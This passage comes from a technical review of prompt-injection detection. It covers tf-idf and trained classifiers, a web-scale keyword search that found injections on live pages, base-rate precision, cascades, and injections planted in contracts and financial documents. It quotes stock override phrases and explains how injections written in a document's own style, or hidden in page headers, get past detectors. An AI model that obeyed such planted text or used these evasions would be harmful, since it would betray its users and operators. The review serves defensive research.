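An obvious remedy is to train the classifier on harmless prompts that use the suspicious words. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, tried this with a tf–idf classifier for e-mail assistants. The classifier flagged 65.2 per cent of the harmless prompts in NotInject when trained on two collections of attacks, LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, and 0.6 per cent after they added NotInject examples to the training data. Detection worsened slightly, with F1 on BIPIA falling from 0.770 to 0.730.

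That success is less general than it looks. One model wrote all the NotInject prompts from a single list of 113 words, so a classifier trained on some of them learns a lot about the rest. Li and Liu did not train their own detector on NotInject because they thought it would make the evaluation unfair.

Shire and Kim's results support the same caution. They added 419 purpose-written harmless prompts to the training data for their two language models. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1 to 0.1 per cent on other purpose-written prompts, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 per cent on the 872 public prompts. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4 to 1.2 per cent on the purpose-written prompts and from 46.1 to 39.0 per cent on the public ones. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim didn't repeat the experiment with tf–idf or try adding examples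 from public conversations, which might work better.

To find the words that were misleading their detector, Li and Liu ran the trained model on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it labelled as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts that it correctly let through rose from 64.3 to 87.3 per cent, and its accuracy on attacks rose from 76.0 to 77.4 per cent. Their detector was a version of DeBERTa, but the method should suit tf–idf even better, since an operator can find the suspect words by sorting the weights.

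Another option is to match the harmless examples to the attacks from the start. *The Mirror Design Pattern* argues that a simple classifier will use any difference between the two groups, including language, length, topic and formatting. Its training set therefore pairs each type of attack in each language with harmless texts of similar format, topic and length. In one comparison, a classifier trained entirely on matched data had an F1 of 0.837, compared with 0.788 for one trained on unmatched data, and mixtures fell in between. This modest gain required no change to the type of model, but the project's classifier still had the high false-positive rates on security documents described in the travel example.

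### Word-based filters in products

*Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, by Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul, describes a filter built on tf–idf at the research arm of the security company Trend Micro. They first tried perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. On SPML, a public collection of prompts, the perplexity scores of attacks and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely. This is evidence against using surprise to detect attacks in this dataset, but perplexity depends on word order and context as well as on how rare the words are, and they tested it with only one small language model, GPT-2.

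They then used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, to reduce each prompt's tf–idf values to three numbers. Principal component analysis reduced these to two, which logistic regression used to decide whether the prompt was an attack. On SPML's test prompts, precision, recall and F1 were all about 0.96.

The attacks and harmless prompts had already formed two distinct clusters before the last step, the only one that used labels. The autoencoder had trained on a mixture that included attacks, so the method is less like a rarity score than it may seem. Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul suggest that the clean separation may also reflect a lack of variety among the attacks in SPML, and they warn that the result may not carry over to attacks on other applications.

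Their warning also applies to *PIDS-Bench*, because 8,423 of its 18,363 attacks (46 per cent) come from SPML. An F1 of about 0.96 from two separate groups is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. When Hashmi and colleagues trained their tf–idf classifier on LLMail-Inject alone and tested it on BIPIA, its AUC was 0.572, not much better than guessing.

Trend Micro's researchers propose running the filter before a prompt reaches the language model, including on the company's Vision One security platform. Their evidence comes from SPML, not from customers' traffic. They recommend combining such a filter with limits on the model's access to confidential data and powerful tools.

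*The Mirror Design Pattern* developed its classifier for Parapet, an open-source system that puts a filter in a similar place. The filter looks for runs of three to five characters instead of whole words, which helps with disguised spellings. It records only whether each run is present, so it doesn't use tf–idf. It takes less than a millisecond per message, compared with a median of 49 milliseconds for the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 on the same machine. On 524 test prompts, it caught 96.0 per cent of attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 44.4 per cent.

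Another system, PromptScreen, does use tf–idf, with a classifier at the centre of a multi-stage pipeline. Parapet's fast filter is also only an early step, followed by slower checks, partly because a score based on characters or words often doesn't show whether a message gives an instruction or merely quotes one.

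## Injections on live web pages and the cost of false alarms

A screen's precision depends on how common attacks are in the text it checks, and on the open web they appear to be rare. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses with a keyword list and confirmed injections on about eight pages per million. At that rate, even a screen that caught every injection and wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would raise mostly false alarms.

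### A keyword search of 1.2 billion addresses

The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of its October 2025 edition, which covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They considered trained detectors and a perplexity filter but judged that both would take too much computation to run on more than a billion pages.

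Their keyword list began with phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations of prompt injection. They picked out the recurring patterns and swapped in other verbs and nouns, which brought the list to 3,963 phrases. They searched with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the phrases in a single pass, so a longer list hardly slows it down.

The search produced 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages. Many were harmless, since tutorials, news articles and documentation quote the same phrases. To sort the matches, the researchers saved 1,000 characters of context for each, noted where in the page's code it appeared, and grouped similar ones. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, one of the technical lines a server sends before the page, because such phrases have no normal use there. For the rest, they inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn the common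 harmless types, then gave the same label to matches with the same surrounding code, address pattern and topic. They opened representative pages in a browser and read the remaining cases one by one. They counted a match only if it worked as an instruction to a model and did not merely quote or explain one. Two reviewers divided the work and cross-checked 200 entries from each share.

This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, spread over just 285 hosts. Slightly under half of the pages that matched the list held a real injection. Much of that success came from the rule about headers, where 5,408 of the confirmed injections were found. Outside headers, only about 30 per cent of matches were real, and the false matches included the kind of security writing that also misled the trained tf–idf filters.

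The researchers found another 3,312 injections by searching for the phrases directly on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Because of this search method, the extra cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are, but the figures below on wording and placement cover all 15,387 injections.

### Familiar wording, and what the search could not find

Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections that shared most of their words into 363 templates. Fifty-four of these templates cover 95 per cent of the cases. The most common, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

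Seven of the ten most widespread templates open with "ignore all previous instructions" and account for 65 per cent of all the injections. In the travel example, the words in that phrase had a mean idf of 1.94, compared with 3.0 for the surrounding guide. The request after it is often just as plain, such as one for a story or an editorial. A rarity score based on single words would probably miss most of these injections.

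The phrases are very rare. If the whole list counts as one term, its document frequency is 20,350 in 1.2 billion, which gives an idf of 11.0, about the same as "exfiltrate" had on the travel pages. Yet more than half of the pages containing a phrase from the list were harmless.

In the study, 99 per cent of the injections try to replace the model's task outright, and 43 per cent add language meant to lift its safety rules. The 99 per cent is largely a product of the search terms. The researchers built their list around phrases for overriding instructions, changing the model's role and extracting hidden context, so they would have missed pages that worded the request differently. The study therefore cannot show how common reworded injections are. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound that may leave out implicit, disguised and non-English injections, and they did not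 search images.

Field reports suggest that attackers also use other wordings. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques seen on live pages. In one December 2025 case, a scam advert for "military glasses" contained hidden text aimed at AI systems that review adverts. The text was framed as new system instructions, but it also included a claim that a compliance team had already validated the advert, and many repetitions of the word "approved". "Approved" is common in business writing, so each repetition would probably lower the page's mean idf.

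Some of the other techniques should be easier for a rarity score to catch. For example, invisible characters and layers of encoding produce strings that hardly any reference corpus contains. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against these attacks, knew of no confirmed case of the advert trick working on a system in use.

### Raw pages and extracted text

About 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Of these, 7,887 were in headers, 1,996 were in structured data (the machine-readable descriptions that sites provide for search engines), and the rest were in code comments and page metadata. The remaining 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements, but site owners had hidden at least 2,703 of them, for example by giving the text the same colour as its background. The researchers could confirm only 236 as visible, and most of the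 others were gone by the time they checked.

Whether a model receives such an instruction depends on how the software prepares the page. Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 pages, each with a different injection, and had 13 models summarise them in four formats. They read all 5,200 outputs to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| Format given to the model | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
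|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models reading plain text. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the code around a hidden instruction gives a model clues that the text isn't part of the article, and that extracting the plain text removes those clues. The rates for HTML and raw responses were low partly because many of these inputs were too long for the model to process.

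The rates probably also combine injections that the model ignored with injections that never reached it. A header is not part of a page's HTML, so an injection in a header should reach the model only in the raw format. In the other three formats, some models may have appeared to resist an instruction they never received. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would go on to click a button or send a message.

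A screen that reads only extracted text can't catch an injection in a header, whatever its threshold. That does no harm if the model also reads only extracted text, but it leaves a large gap in coverage if the model gets the raw response.

Scoring the raw page closes that gap but creates other problems. If the 1,000 words of the coastal guide come with 4,000 words of code, the 20-word passage makes up 0.4 per cent of the text instead of 2 per cent. Code is also full of file names, tracking numbers and style labels that are rare in any collection of prose, so almost every raw page would look unusual compared with a corpus of extracted text. The operator needs a reference corpus in the same format as the pages.

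Scoring each part of the page separately might work better. Headers are short, so an injection would fill most of one, and an English sentence should stand out against a corpus of other headers, where even "ignore" and "previous" would be unusual. The stock phrase, which rarely gets a high rarity score word by word, would get one here. This is only a proposal, since Khodayari and colleagues did not compute rarity scores. Either way, the screen should score everything the model will receive, and there is little point in flagging text that the software will strip out.

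### Eight pages in a million

The 9,676 confirmed pages come to 8.06 per million addresses. Suppose a screen catches every one of them and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Out of a million pages, it flags 8 with injections and about 1,000 without, so its precision is 8/1,008, or 0.8 per cent. The general formula, for a prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f, is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

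Injections are more common in some kinds of text than in others. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, estimate that at least 0.01 per cent of résumés uploaded to the job site Indeed contain an injection, about 12 times the rate on the web. The table assumes perfect recall, and its last row is an invented case.

| Texts | Injections per million | Precision at 0.1% false positives | Precision at 1% false positives |
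|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Résumés | 100 | 9% | 1% |
| A store under heavy attack | 10,000 | 91% | 50% |

A screen that catches every injection on ordinary web pages would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0008 per cent for half of its flags to be correct. The keyword list came close to that rate, wrongly matching 10,674 pages out of 1.2 billion, or 0.0009 per cent. A rarity score with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would have left the researchers with 1.2 million harmless pages to sort through. The list was precise but missed an unknown number of injections, whereas a rarity score can flag wording that nobody has thought to list, provided the words are rare.

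An agent that reads 1,000 pages a day would get about one false alarm a day from the 0.1 per cent screen and encounter a real injection about once every four months. How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged pages. A person who had to review every flagged page would open about 124 harmless ones for each one with an injection, and would probably soon stop reading carefully. If the software skips flagged pages instead, the operator loses one page in a thousand. A travel assistant can find another guide to the same coast, but a company that screens invoices needs to process every one.

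Many of the injections are also less dangerous than the word "attack" suggests. Of the 15,387 injections, 8,894 tried to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce rubbish. There were 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. Only 13 tried to extract private data. Models also ignored most of the injections in the summary test. Even at the highest success rate, 8 per cent, the 0.1 per cent screen would raise roughly 1,550 false alarms for each injection that would have succeeded.

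These calculations use a prevalence that is certainly too low. If the search missed nine injections for every one it found, the true rate would be ten times higher and precision would be 7.5 per cent. The rate may also be rising. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis of Common Crawl that found a 32 per cent increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. An increase of that size in all injections would raise precision only from 0.8 to about 1.1 per cent.

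A bigger problem is that the average rate of injections across the web may be very different from the rate one agent encounters. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and more common in some categories, including job listings, web hosting and shopping. Common Crawl doesn't reach most pages behind a login, and a site can show an injection to AI agents while sending Common Crawl's crawler a clean page.

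Web-wide averages are even less useful against an attacker who has chosen a target. Such an attacker can e-mail a company's assistant, fill in the company's contact form or edit a page the assistant is known to visit, however many clean pages there are elsewhere. A private document store may contain no injections for years and then receive ten in an afternoon from one stolen account, so nobody can calculate a screen's precision there from the web figures. A screen that is nearly useless for general browsing could still be worthwhile for the store. Its operator can also watch for documents that come up unusually often for sensitive questions.

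### Passing suspicious texts to a better detector

A fast score could flag suspicious texts for a slower, more accurate detector, which would make the final decision and dismiss most of the false alarms. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade.

Checking flagged pages with a second detector reduces false alarms. If the rare-word score flags 0.1 per cent of harmless web pages and the second detector wrongly confirms 1 per cent of those, 10 false alarms per million pages remain. If both stages catch every injection, precision rises from 0.8 per cent to about 45 per cent.

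Using two stages can also save a lot of time. If the first stage takes time c₁ per text, the second takes c₂, and the first forwards a share φ of the texts, the average time per text is c₁ + φc₂. When attacks are rare, φ nearly equals the first stage's false-positive rate.

Recall is the weak point, because a cascade catches an attack only if both stages flag it:

recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂,

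where r₁ is the recall of the first stage and r₂ is the share of forwarded attacks that the second one catches. Since r₂ can't exceed 1, the cascade can never catch more than the first stage does. A first stage with a recall of 30 per cent, followed by a detector that catches 95 per cent of what it sees, gives 28.5 per cent. Replacing the second detector with a perfect one would add only 1.5 points. In Thornton's test on the security forum, mean idf caught 66.7 per cent of planted documents by the more favourable of the two conflicting tables, so a cascade that began with that score and threshold would have missed at least a third of them.

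The usual remedy is to loosen the first threshold. If the first stage forwards 5 per cent of harmless texts, the slow detector still skips the other 95 per cent, and the first stage may catch more attacks. This works only if attacks tend to score higher than clean texts, and injections written in ordinary words may not.

#### Outliers among Swedish government documents

*Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation* (Källman and Sjödahl, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, shows the effect of a weak first stage. Källman and Sjödahl searched for injections in the document store of an assistant for Sweden's public sector. Their first stage measured how far a passage's embedding lay from the others, so it detected unusual meaning rather than rare words. They tried HDBSCAN, which flags passages outside any dense cluster, and Isolation Forest, which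 flags passages that are easy to separate from the rest. The second stage was a trained injection classifier, ProtectAI v2, which was run on English translations of the passages.

The larger of their two collections held about 16,800 passages from the Swedish government, to which they added 300 injections.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on every passage | 64.0% | 1.0% | 0.592 | 2,073 s |
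| HDBSCAN alone | 39.0% | 36.8% | 0.036 | 66 s |
| HDBSCAN, then classifier | 28.3% | 0.7% | 0.339 | 825 s |
| Isolation Forest alone | 22.7% | 21.4% | 0.035 | 52 s |
| Isolation Forest, then classifier | 13.3% | 0.1% | 0.220 | 440 s |

The cascade with HDBSCAN took 40 per cent as long as the full scan and found fewer than half as many injections. HDBSCAN did little better than picking passages at random, which probably explains the low recall. It flagged 39.0 per cent of the injections and 36.8 per cent of the harmless passages (second row). Sending a random 36.8 per cent of passages to the classifier would have given a recall of about 24 per cent, not far below the cascade's 28.3 per cent. The time saved is also about what we would expect from classifying that much less text.

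Källman and Sjödahl acknowledge that they tuned the first stage on the same known injections, so these results are probably optimistic. In the smaller collection, recall was 8.7 per cent with Isolation Forest alone and 10.9 per cent when the classifier followed it. Adding the classifier can't raise recall if both figures come from the same set of flagged passages, so the runs must have differed in some way. The thesis recommends the combined approach as a balance between speed and detection, but its own results for prompt injection provide weak support for that recommendation.

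#### Résumés at Indeed

RAPIDS, the résumé system, has a much stronger first stage. Augey and colleagues at Indeed further trained Sentinel-v2, a small language model already trained to detect injections, on résumés with and without planted instructions. The model measures how closely a text resembles known attacks and uses no word-rarity statistics. RAPIDS then sends flagged texts to GPT-5-mini, a larger OpenAI model.

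The main test used 1,945 real résumés, 168 of which contained injections written by actual applicants. The first stage forwarded 3.52 per cent of the harmless ones. With GPT-5-mini on its low reasoning setting, the cascade caught 165 of the 168 attacks, while GPT-5-mini caught 166 when it read every résumé. The cascade reduced the average time per résumé from 2,441 to 115 milliseconds. It also reduced the fees for a million résumés from $389 to about $14, consistent with the cost formula (3.52 per cent of $389 is $13.70).

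The extra training made this possible, raising the share of real attacks that Sentinel-v2 caught at its normal threshold from 1.8 per cent to 88.7 per cent. The attacks it still missed were mostly short, plain sentences diluted by the surrounding résumé, just as surrounding text weakened the mean in the coastal guide. Lowering the threshold caught most of them. A list of 35 phrases caught 36.9 per cent of the real attacks with no false alarms, so a cascade that started with the list could have caught no more than that, however good its second stage.

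The threshold may not carry over to new texts. Augey and colleagues set it using synthetic attacks. Sentinel-v2 forwarded only slightly more harmless résumés in the real test than in the synthetic one, but for another model, Defender-Large, the share forwarded rose from 11.4 to 67.2 per cent, which would have removed most of the savings.

The recall figures also need some caution, because Indeed found its real attacks by having a language model flag suspicious résumés, and any attack the model missed could not have entered the test. The low base rate still limits precision. The cascade wrongly flagged 3 of the 1,777 harmless résumés, or 0.17 per cent. If that rate held across all uploads, a million résumés would produce about 1,700 false alarms and 98 correct ones, for a precision of 5.5 per cent. Three errors are too few for a firm estimate, and the harmless résumés in the test may have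 been harder to classify than average.

Augey and colleagues recommend using some of the savings to send a random sample of unflagged résumés to the second stage. This would catch few extra attacks. If the first stage caught 30 per cent, passing on 5 per cent of the rest would raise the maximum share of attacks the system could catch only to 33.5 per cent. The sample is mainly useful for showing the operator that the first stage is missing attacks, and because attacks are so rare, even that could take a very large number of résumés.

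#### Word repetition in TriShieldRAG

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested a defence whose first stage does use word statistics, though they measure repetition and need no reference corpus. If ω is the share of a document's words that are distinct and ε is the share taken up by its most frequent word, the repetition score is

0.6 × (1 − ω) + 2 × max(0, ε − 0.12),

capped at 1. A 100-word document with 70 distinct words, the commonest of which appears eight times, scores 0.18. The first stage also adds up points for a few fixed patterns, including 0.5 if the document contains the user's question word for word. It blocks a document if either score reaches 0.5. A third check, for unusual embeddings, was inactive in the tests.

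The planted documents contained false facts but no instructions to the model, so the results apply only indirectly to prompt injection. On a collection of 2.7 million passages, the full defence cut the attack's success rate from 79 to 1 per cent, but the word statistics did not contribute to this drop. The first stage blocked every planted document solely because it repeated the question, which gave it a repetition score of exactly 0.5. When Mohanty and colleagues changed the documents' formatting to remove this pattern, the scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.31 and the first stage blocked none of the 500 documents.

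Unlike in a cascade of the kind described above, TriShieldRAG's later stages examine the documents that the first one lets through. An attack therefore has to get past every stage, which should make the system safer. Even so, after the change in formatting, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the defence and 56 per cent without it. Three stages that each missed 40 per cent of attacks independently would together let through only 6.4 per cent, but TriShieldRAG's later stages did not fail independently. One ranks documents partly by how much vocabulary they share with the others retrieved, and the planted documents resembled one another. The last has three language models vote on the answer, but all three read the same documents.

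The last stage also raised false alarms. When the three models disagree, it discards the least trusted documents and searches again. In a test with no planted documents, the models sometimes disagreed only because they had phrased the same fact differently. Mohanty and colleagues found that the system threw out a genuine document for 11 of the 100 questions.

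## Injections written in the vocabulary of finance and law

A company that reviews contracts with a language model often receives them from the other side of a negotiation, which may gain if the model misreads a clause. An instruction planted in such a contract can use the same words as the genuine clauses around it, and one planted in a financial report can read like an analyst's conclusion. Researchers have tested trained detectors, keyword patterns, prompted language models and rewriting tools on such text, but apparently not mean idf. The closest test measured perplexity and found the planted financial text more predictable than the genuine text.

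### Planted clauses in commercial contracts

Heimann and colleagues, who work at the contract-review company Ivo AI, ran the contract test mentioned in the travel example. They used 683 commercial contracts from the company's own system and 510 from CUAD, a public collection of contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The median contract in each collection fills 13 windows of 512 tokens, and a detector flags a contract if any window passes the threshold.

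The review question is whether a contract promises a measurable level of service, such as a guaranteed uptime. Nine planted passages are meant to control the answer. Four are blunt, with stock override phrases or imitations of system messages. The other five are written like a lawyer's work, as drafting notes or clauses about how reviewers should record, cite or omit something. Three more passages contain no instruction, only a claim that lawyers have already settled the matter or moved it to another document. The two harmless controls are an ordinary clause about sending notices and a request that AI reviewers mention the contract's effective date.

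Heimann and colleagues inserted each passage into 60 contracts from each collection. They tested eleven guards (small trained classifiers that anyone can download), five keyword patterns and two Claude models. The false-positive rates below use each detector's normal threshold. Recall is measured on the nine instructions, with the guards' thresholds set to allow 1 per cent false positives.

| Detector | False positives, company contracts | False positives, CUAD | Recall, company contracts | Recall, CUAD |
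|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 0.2% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
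| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Five keyword patterns | 0.3% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |

Some of the lowest recall figures are unstable because many texts tied with scores near 1. The Claude models have no recall figures here because their coarse confidence ratings didn't allow a threshold of exactly 1 per cent.

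The five patterns match stock commands to ignore, disregard or forget earlier instructions. Heimann and colleagues wrote them before scoring any contracts. The patterns caught two of the nine instructions, both blunt, and wrongly flagged two of the company's 683 contracts. No guard had both higher recall and fewer false alarms than the patterns.

Contract length accounts for some of the false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran many of the same guards on short extracts from e-mails, web pages and software documentation, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8 per cent of them. If its errors were independent and occurred at that rate in each of 13 windows, it would flag about 40 per cent of contracts, which is close to its actual rate on CUAD. PIGuard flagged 9.4 per cent of the extracts, so by the same calculation it would flag 72 per cent of contracts, but it flagged only 9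 to 12 per cent. The comparison is rough because Liu's extracts were shorter than the windows, but it suggests that at least some guards are not unusually prone to false alarms on contracts.

A guard's results on other material are a poor guide to how it will do on contracts. Horizon Labs was the best of the 15 detectors that Liu tested on the output of agents' tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. It caught 82.2 and 100 per cent of the injections in two tests at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data in form. Even within contracts, changing the subject of the planted text made a large difference. When the text was about confidentiality instead of service levels, ProtectAI v2 went from below chance to moderately good at scoring altered contracts above the originals, while deepset got worse.

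### Clauses that override other clauses

Ordinary contracts contain many sentences that resemble injections. A clause that begins with "notwithstanding" prevails over conflicting clauses elsewhere, and a standard closing clause cancels all earlier agreements between the parties. Most obligations are written as commands with "shall". Some contracts contain legitimate directions to AI reviewers. So a detector can't treat override language, or even an instruction addressed to a machine, as proof of an attack.

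Heimann and colleagues tested which features the guards responded to by building 504 sentences from every combination of six instructions (one of them harmless), two addressees, "must" or "shall", three openings and seven topics. Adding the familiar phrase about ignoring previous instructions raised the average score from the larger Prompt Guard 2 model from 0.04 to 0.94, while adding "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" instead lowered it slightly. Either opening raised ProtectAI v2's score by 0.46, which may help explain why it flagged so many harmless contracts.

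Most guards barely distinguished harmful instructions from the harmless one. Wolf Defender did best, flagging the harmful ones 27.9 percentage points more often. Horizon Labs flagged them slightly less often than the harmless one. It had the highest recall in the main test, but it often responded to the harmless controls too. On the company's contracts, a planted instruction raised its score in about 90 per cent of comparisons with the unaltered contract, and a harmless insertion raised it in about 83 per cent.

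The instructions in legal style were hard to detect even without a contract around them. When each passage was tested on its own, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged two of the four blunt ones and none of the five in legal style. Horizon Labs flagged all four blunt passages but only two of the five legal ones. Splitting a document into smaller windows can't help a detector that gives the instruction a low score on its own.

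The guards did even worse on the three passages that claimed the matter was already settled. Apart from deepset and DistilBERT, which also flagged every unaltered contract in this test, only Prompt Guard 1 flagged any of these passages when they were tested alone. When the passages were inside contracts, Prompt Guard 1 flagged them no more often than the harmless controls. The passages could mislead a reviewer, but they contain no command, so they fall outside what the guards' developers trained them to find.

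### Language models as contract screeners

The two Claude models did much better. Heimann and colleagues asked them to judge whom an instruction was aimed at and what effect it would have, so the models could consider its purpose as well as its wording. Opus gave every contract with a planted instruction a higher score than the same contract without it. Haiku came close, but it also flagged about 80 per cent of contracts containing the harmless request to mention the effective date.

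Heimann and colleagues then had Opus check only the passages that Haiku flagged. This cascade caught 90.0 per cent of the planted instructions in the company's contracts. It raised no false alarms on clean contracts or on the harmless request, and cost less than a sixth as much as checking everything with Opus. It worked far better than the cascade used on Swedish government documents because Haiku was a strong first stage.

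Claude's false-positive rates are less certain than they appear in the table. Haiku's rates of 1.7 and 5.0 per cent correspond to one and three contracts out of 60, so the Claude models probably screened only the 60 test contracts from each collection. Zero false alarms in 60 contracts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 per cent. The paper also gives two AUCs for how well the best guard tells altered contracts from originals, 0.814 in the text and 0.898 in the main table. If the table is right, Claude's lead is smaller but still clear.

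The planted instructions were all artificial, because few real examples are known. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them* (Koebler, 2026) describes a much cruder real case, in which a US court filing contained a command in capital letters to any AI model reading it. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court document* (2026) reports that the text was white and in 3-point type, and that the judge revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically. Software can find such text by checking its size and colour, regardless of its wording.

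### When the planted text matches the document

Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, compared blunt injections with passages that had the same aim but matched the document's style. The test had 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general knowledge, each with a document of 200 to 400 words. The detector was a language model prompted with three blunt injections and two clean documents as examples. Pai ran the test with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

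| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, blunt injections | 93.8% | 100% |
| Recall, matching passages | 9.7% | 55.6% |
| Drop in recall, finance | 74.1 points | 28.9 points |
| Drop in recall, law | 93.3 points | 53.3 points |
| Drop in recall, general | 86.7 points | 40.0 points |
| Attack success, blunt injections | 18.9% | 55.4% |
| Attack success, matching passages | 11.8% | 65.9% |

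Recall fell most on legal documents, but it fell more on general documents, such as news and encyclopedia articles, than on financial ones. Injections could therefore avoid detection without professional vocabulary. Pai attributes the misses to a lack of override phrases and other obvious signs of an instruction.

The examples in the prompt probably contributed too, because all three injections were blunt. After Pai added one matching passage from each field, Gemini's recall on such passages rose from 54.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Llama's rose only from 11.1 to 19.4 per cent. The results don't include a false-positive rate, so part of Gemini's improvement could have come from flagging more text of every kind.

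Attacks that matched the document succeeded less often on Llama, but far more of them got past the detector. If detection and success were independent, about 1.2 per cent of the blunt attacks on Llama would both escape detection and succeed, compared with 10.7 per cent of the matching ones. For Gemini, the figures would be zero and 29 per cent. With either model, an attacker would therefore gain by matching the document, unless the passages that escape detection are also the least persuasive.

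Some of Pai's counts don't add up. Of 135 matching passages tested on Llama, Pai counts 14 as caught and 122 as missed, a total of 136. Pai then divides the 122 missed passages into 118 high-confidence and 12 low-confidence verdicts, a total of 130. These errors are far too small to explain a drop of 84 points. However, the 135 trials covered only 45 tasks, so the trials provide less evidence than 135 separate documents would. Both models also date from 2024 or early 2025. The newer Claude models did much better on contracts, though their tests used a different prompt and different attacks.

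Pai also tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which caught 11.1 per cent of the blunt injections and none of the matching passages. Pai took this to confirm that safety classifiers in real use shared the weakness. In a later paper in *PARSE*, Pai (2026) explains that Llama Guard 3 was built to find harmful content such as violence and hate speech, not injections. The matching passages in that test were also substitutes, because Pai had not kept the originals. The result therefore provides almost no evidence of how well an injection detector would do.

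### Marking, repeating and rewriting the document

If a screen misses an injection, the operator can still try to make the model less likely to follow it. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested several ways to do this on the same 45 tasks. Spotlighting puts markers around a document to label it as untrusted. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document. In paraphrasing, another model, here Claude Haiku, first rewrites the document in neutral language. The table shows how often attacks with matching passages succeeded.

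| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |

Paraphrasing was the only one of these defences that clearly helped all three models. Without a defence, injections succeeded most often in financial documents for every model, at rates of 26.7 to 33.3 per cent. Paraphrasing reduced these rates to between 3.3 and 13.3 per cent.

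The success rates without a defence are hard to reconcile with those in the earlier study. Blunt attacks on Gemini now succeeded 38.9 per cent of the time and matching ones 21.1 per cent, whereas in the earlier study matching attacks succeeded more often. The blunt attacks now used one template instead of 20, but that doesn't explain why the success rate of matching attacks fell from 65.9 to 21.1 per cent on the same tasks. Attack success evidently depends on details of the test, so it remains unclear which kind works better on Gemini.

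The paper also misdescribes the earlier results. It says Llama Guard 3 detected blunt attacks, although that model caught only one in nine. It puts the drop in detection at 80 to 100 points across models, but Gemini's was 44.4 points.

The 45 tasks used artificial documents. For *PARSE*, Pai used 122 real ones: company filings, US federal rules, medical and AI research abstracts, and reports on software failures. Each was cut to its first 500 words. A language model wrote the tasks and the planted passages, and no person checked them. Pai built a defence, also called PARSE, and tested it on these documents with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model under attack.

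| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Sandwiching | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

This time, paraphrasing reduced the number of successful attacks only from 31 to 30. It also removed information that users needed. In one company filing, it replaced exact sales figures with a remark about substantial growth.

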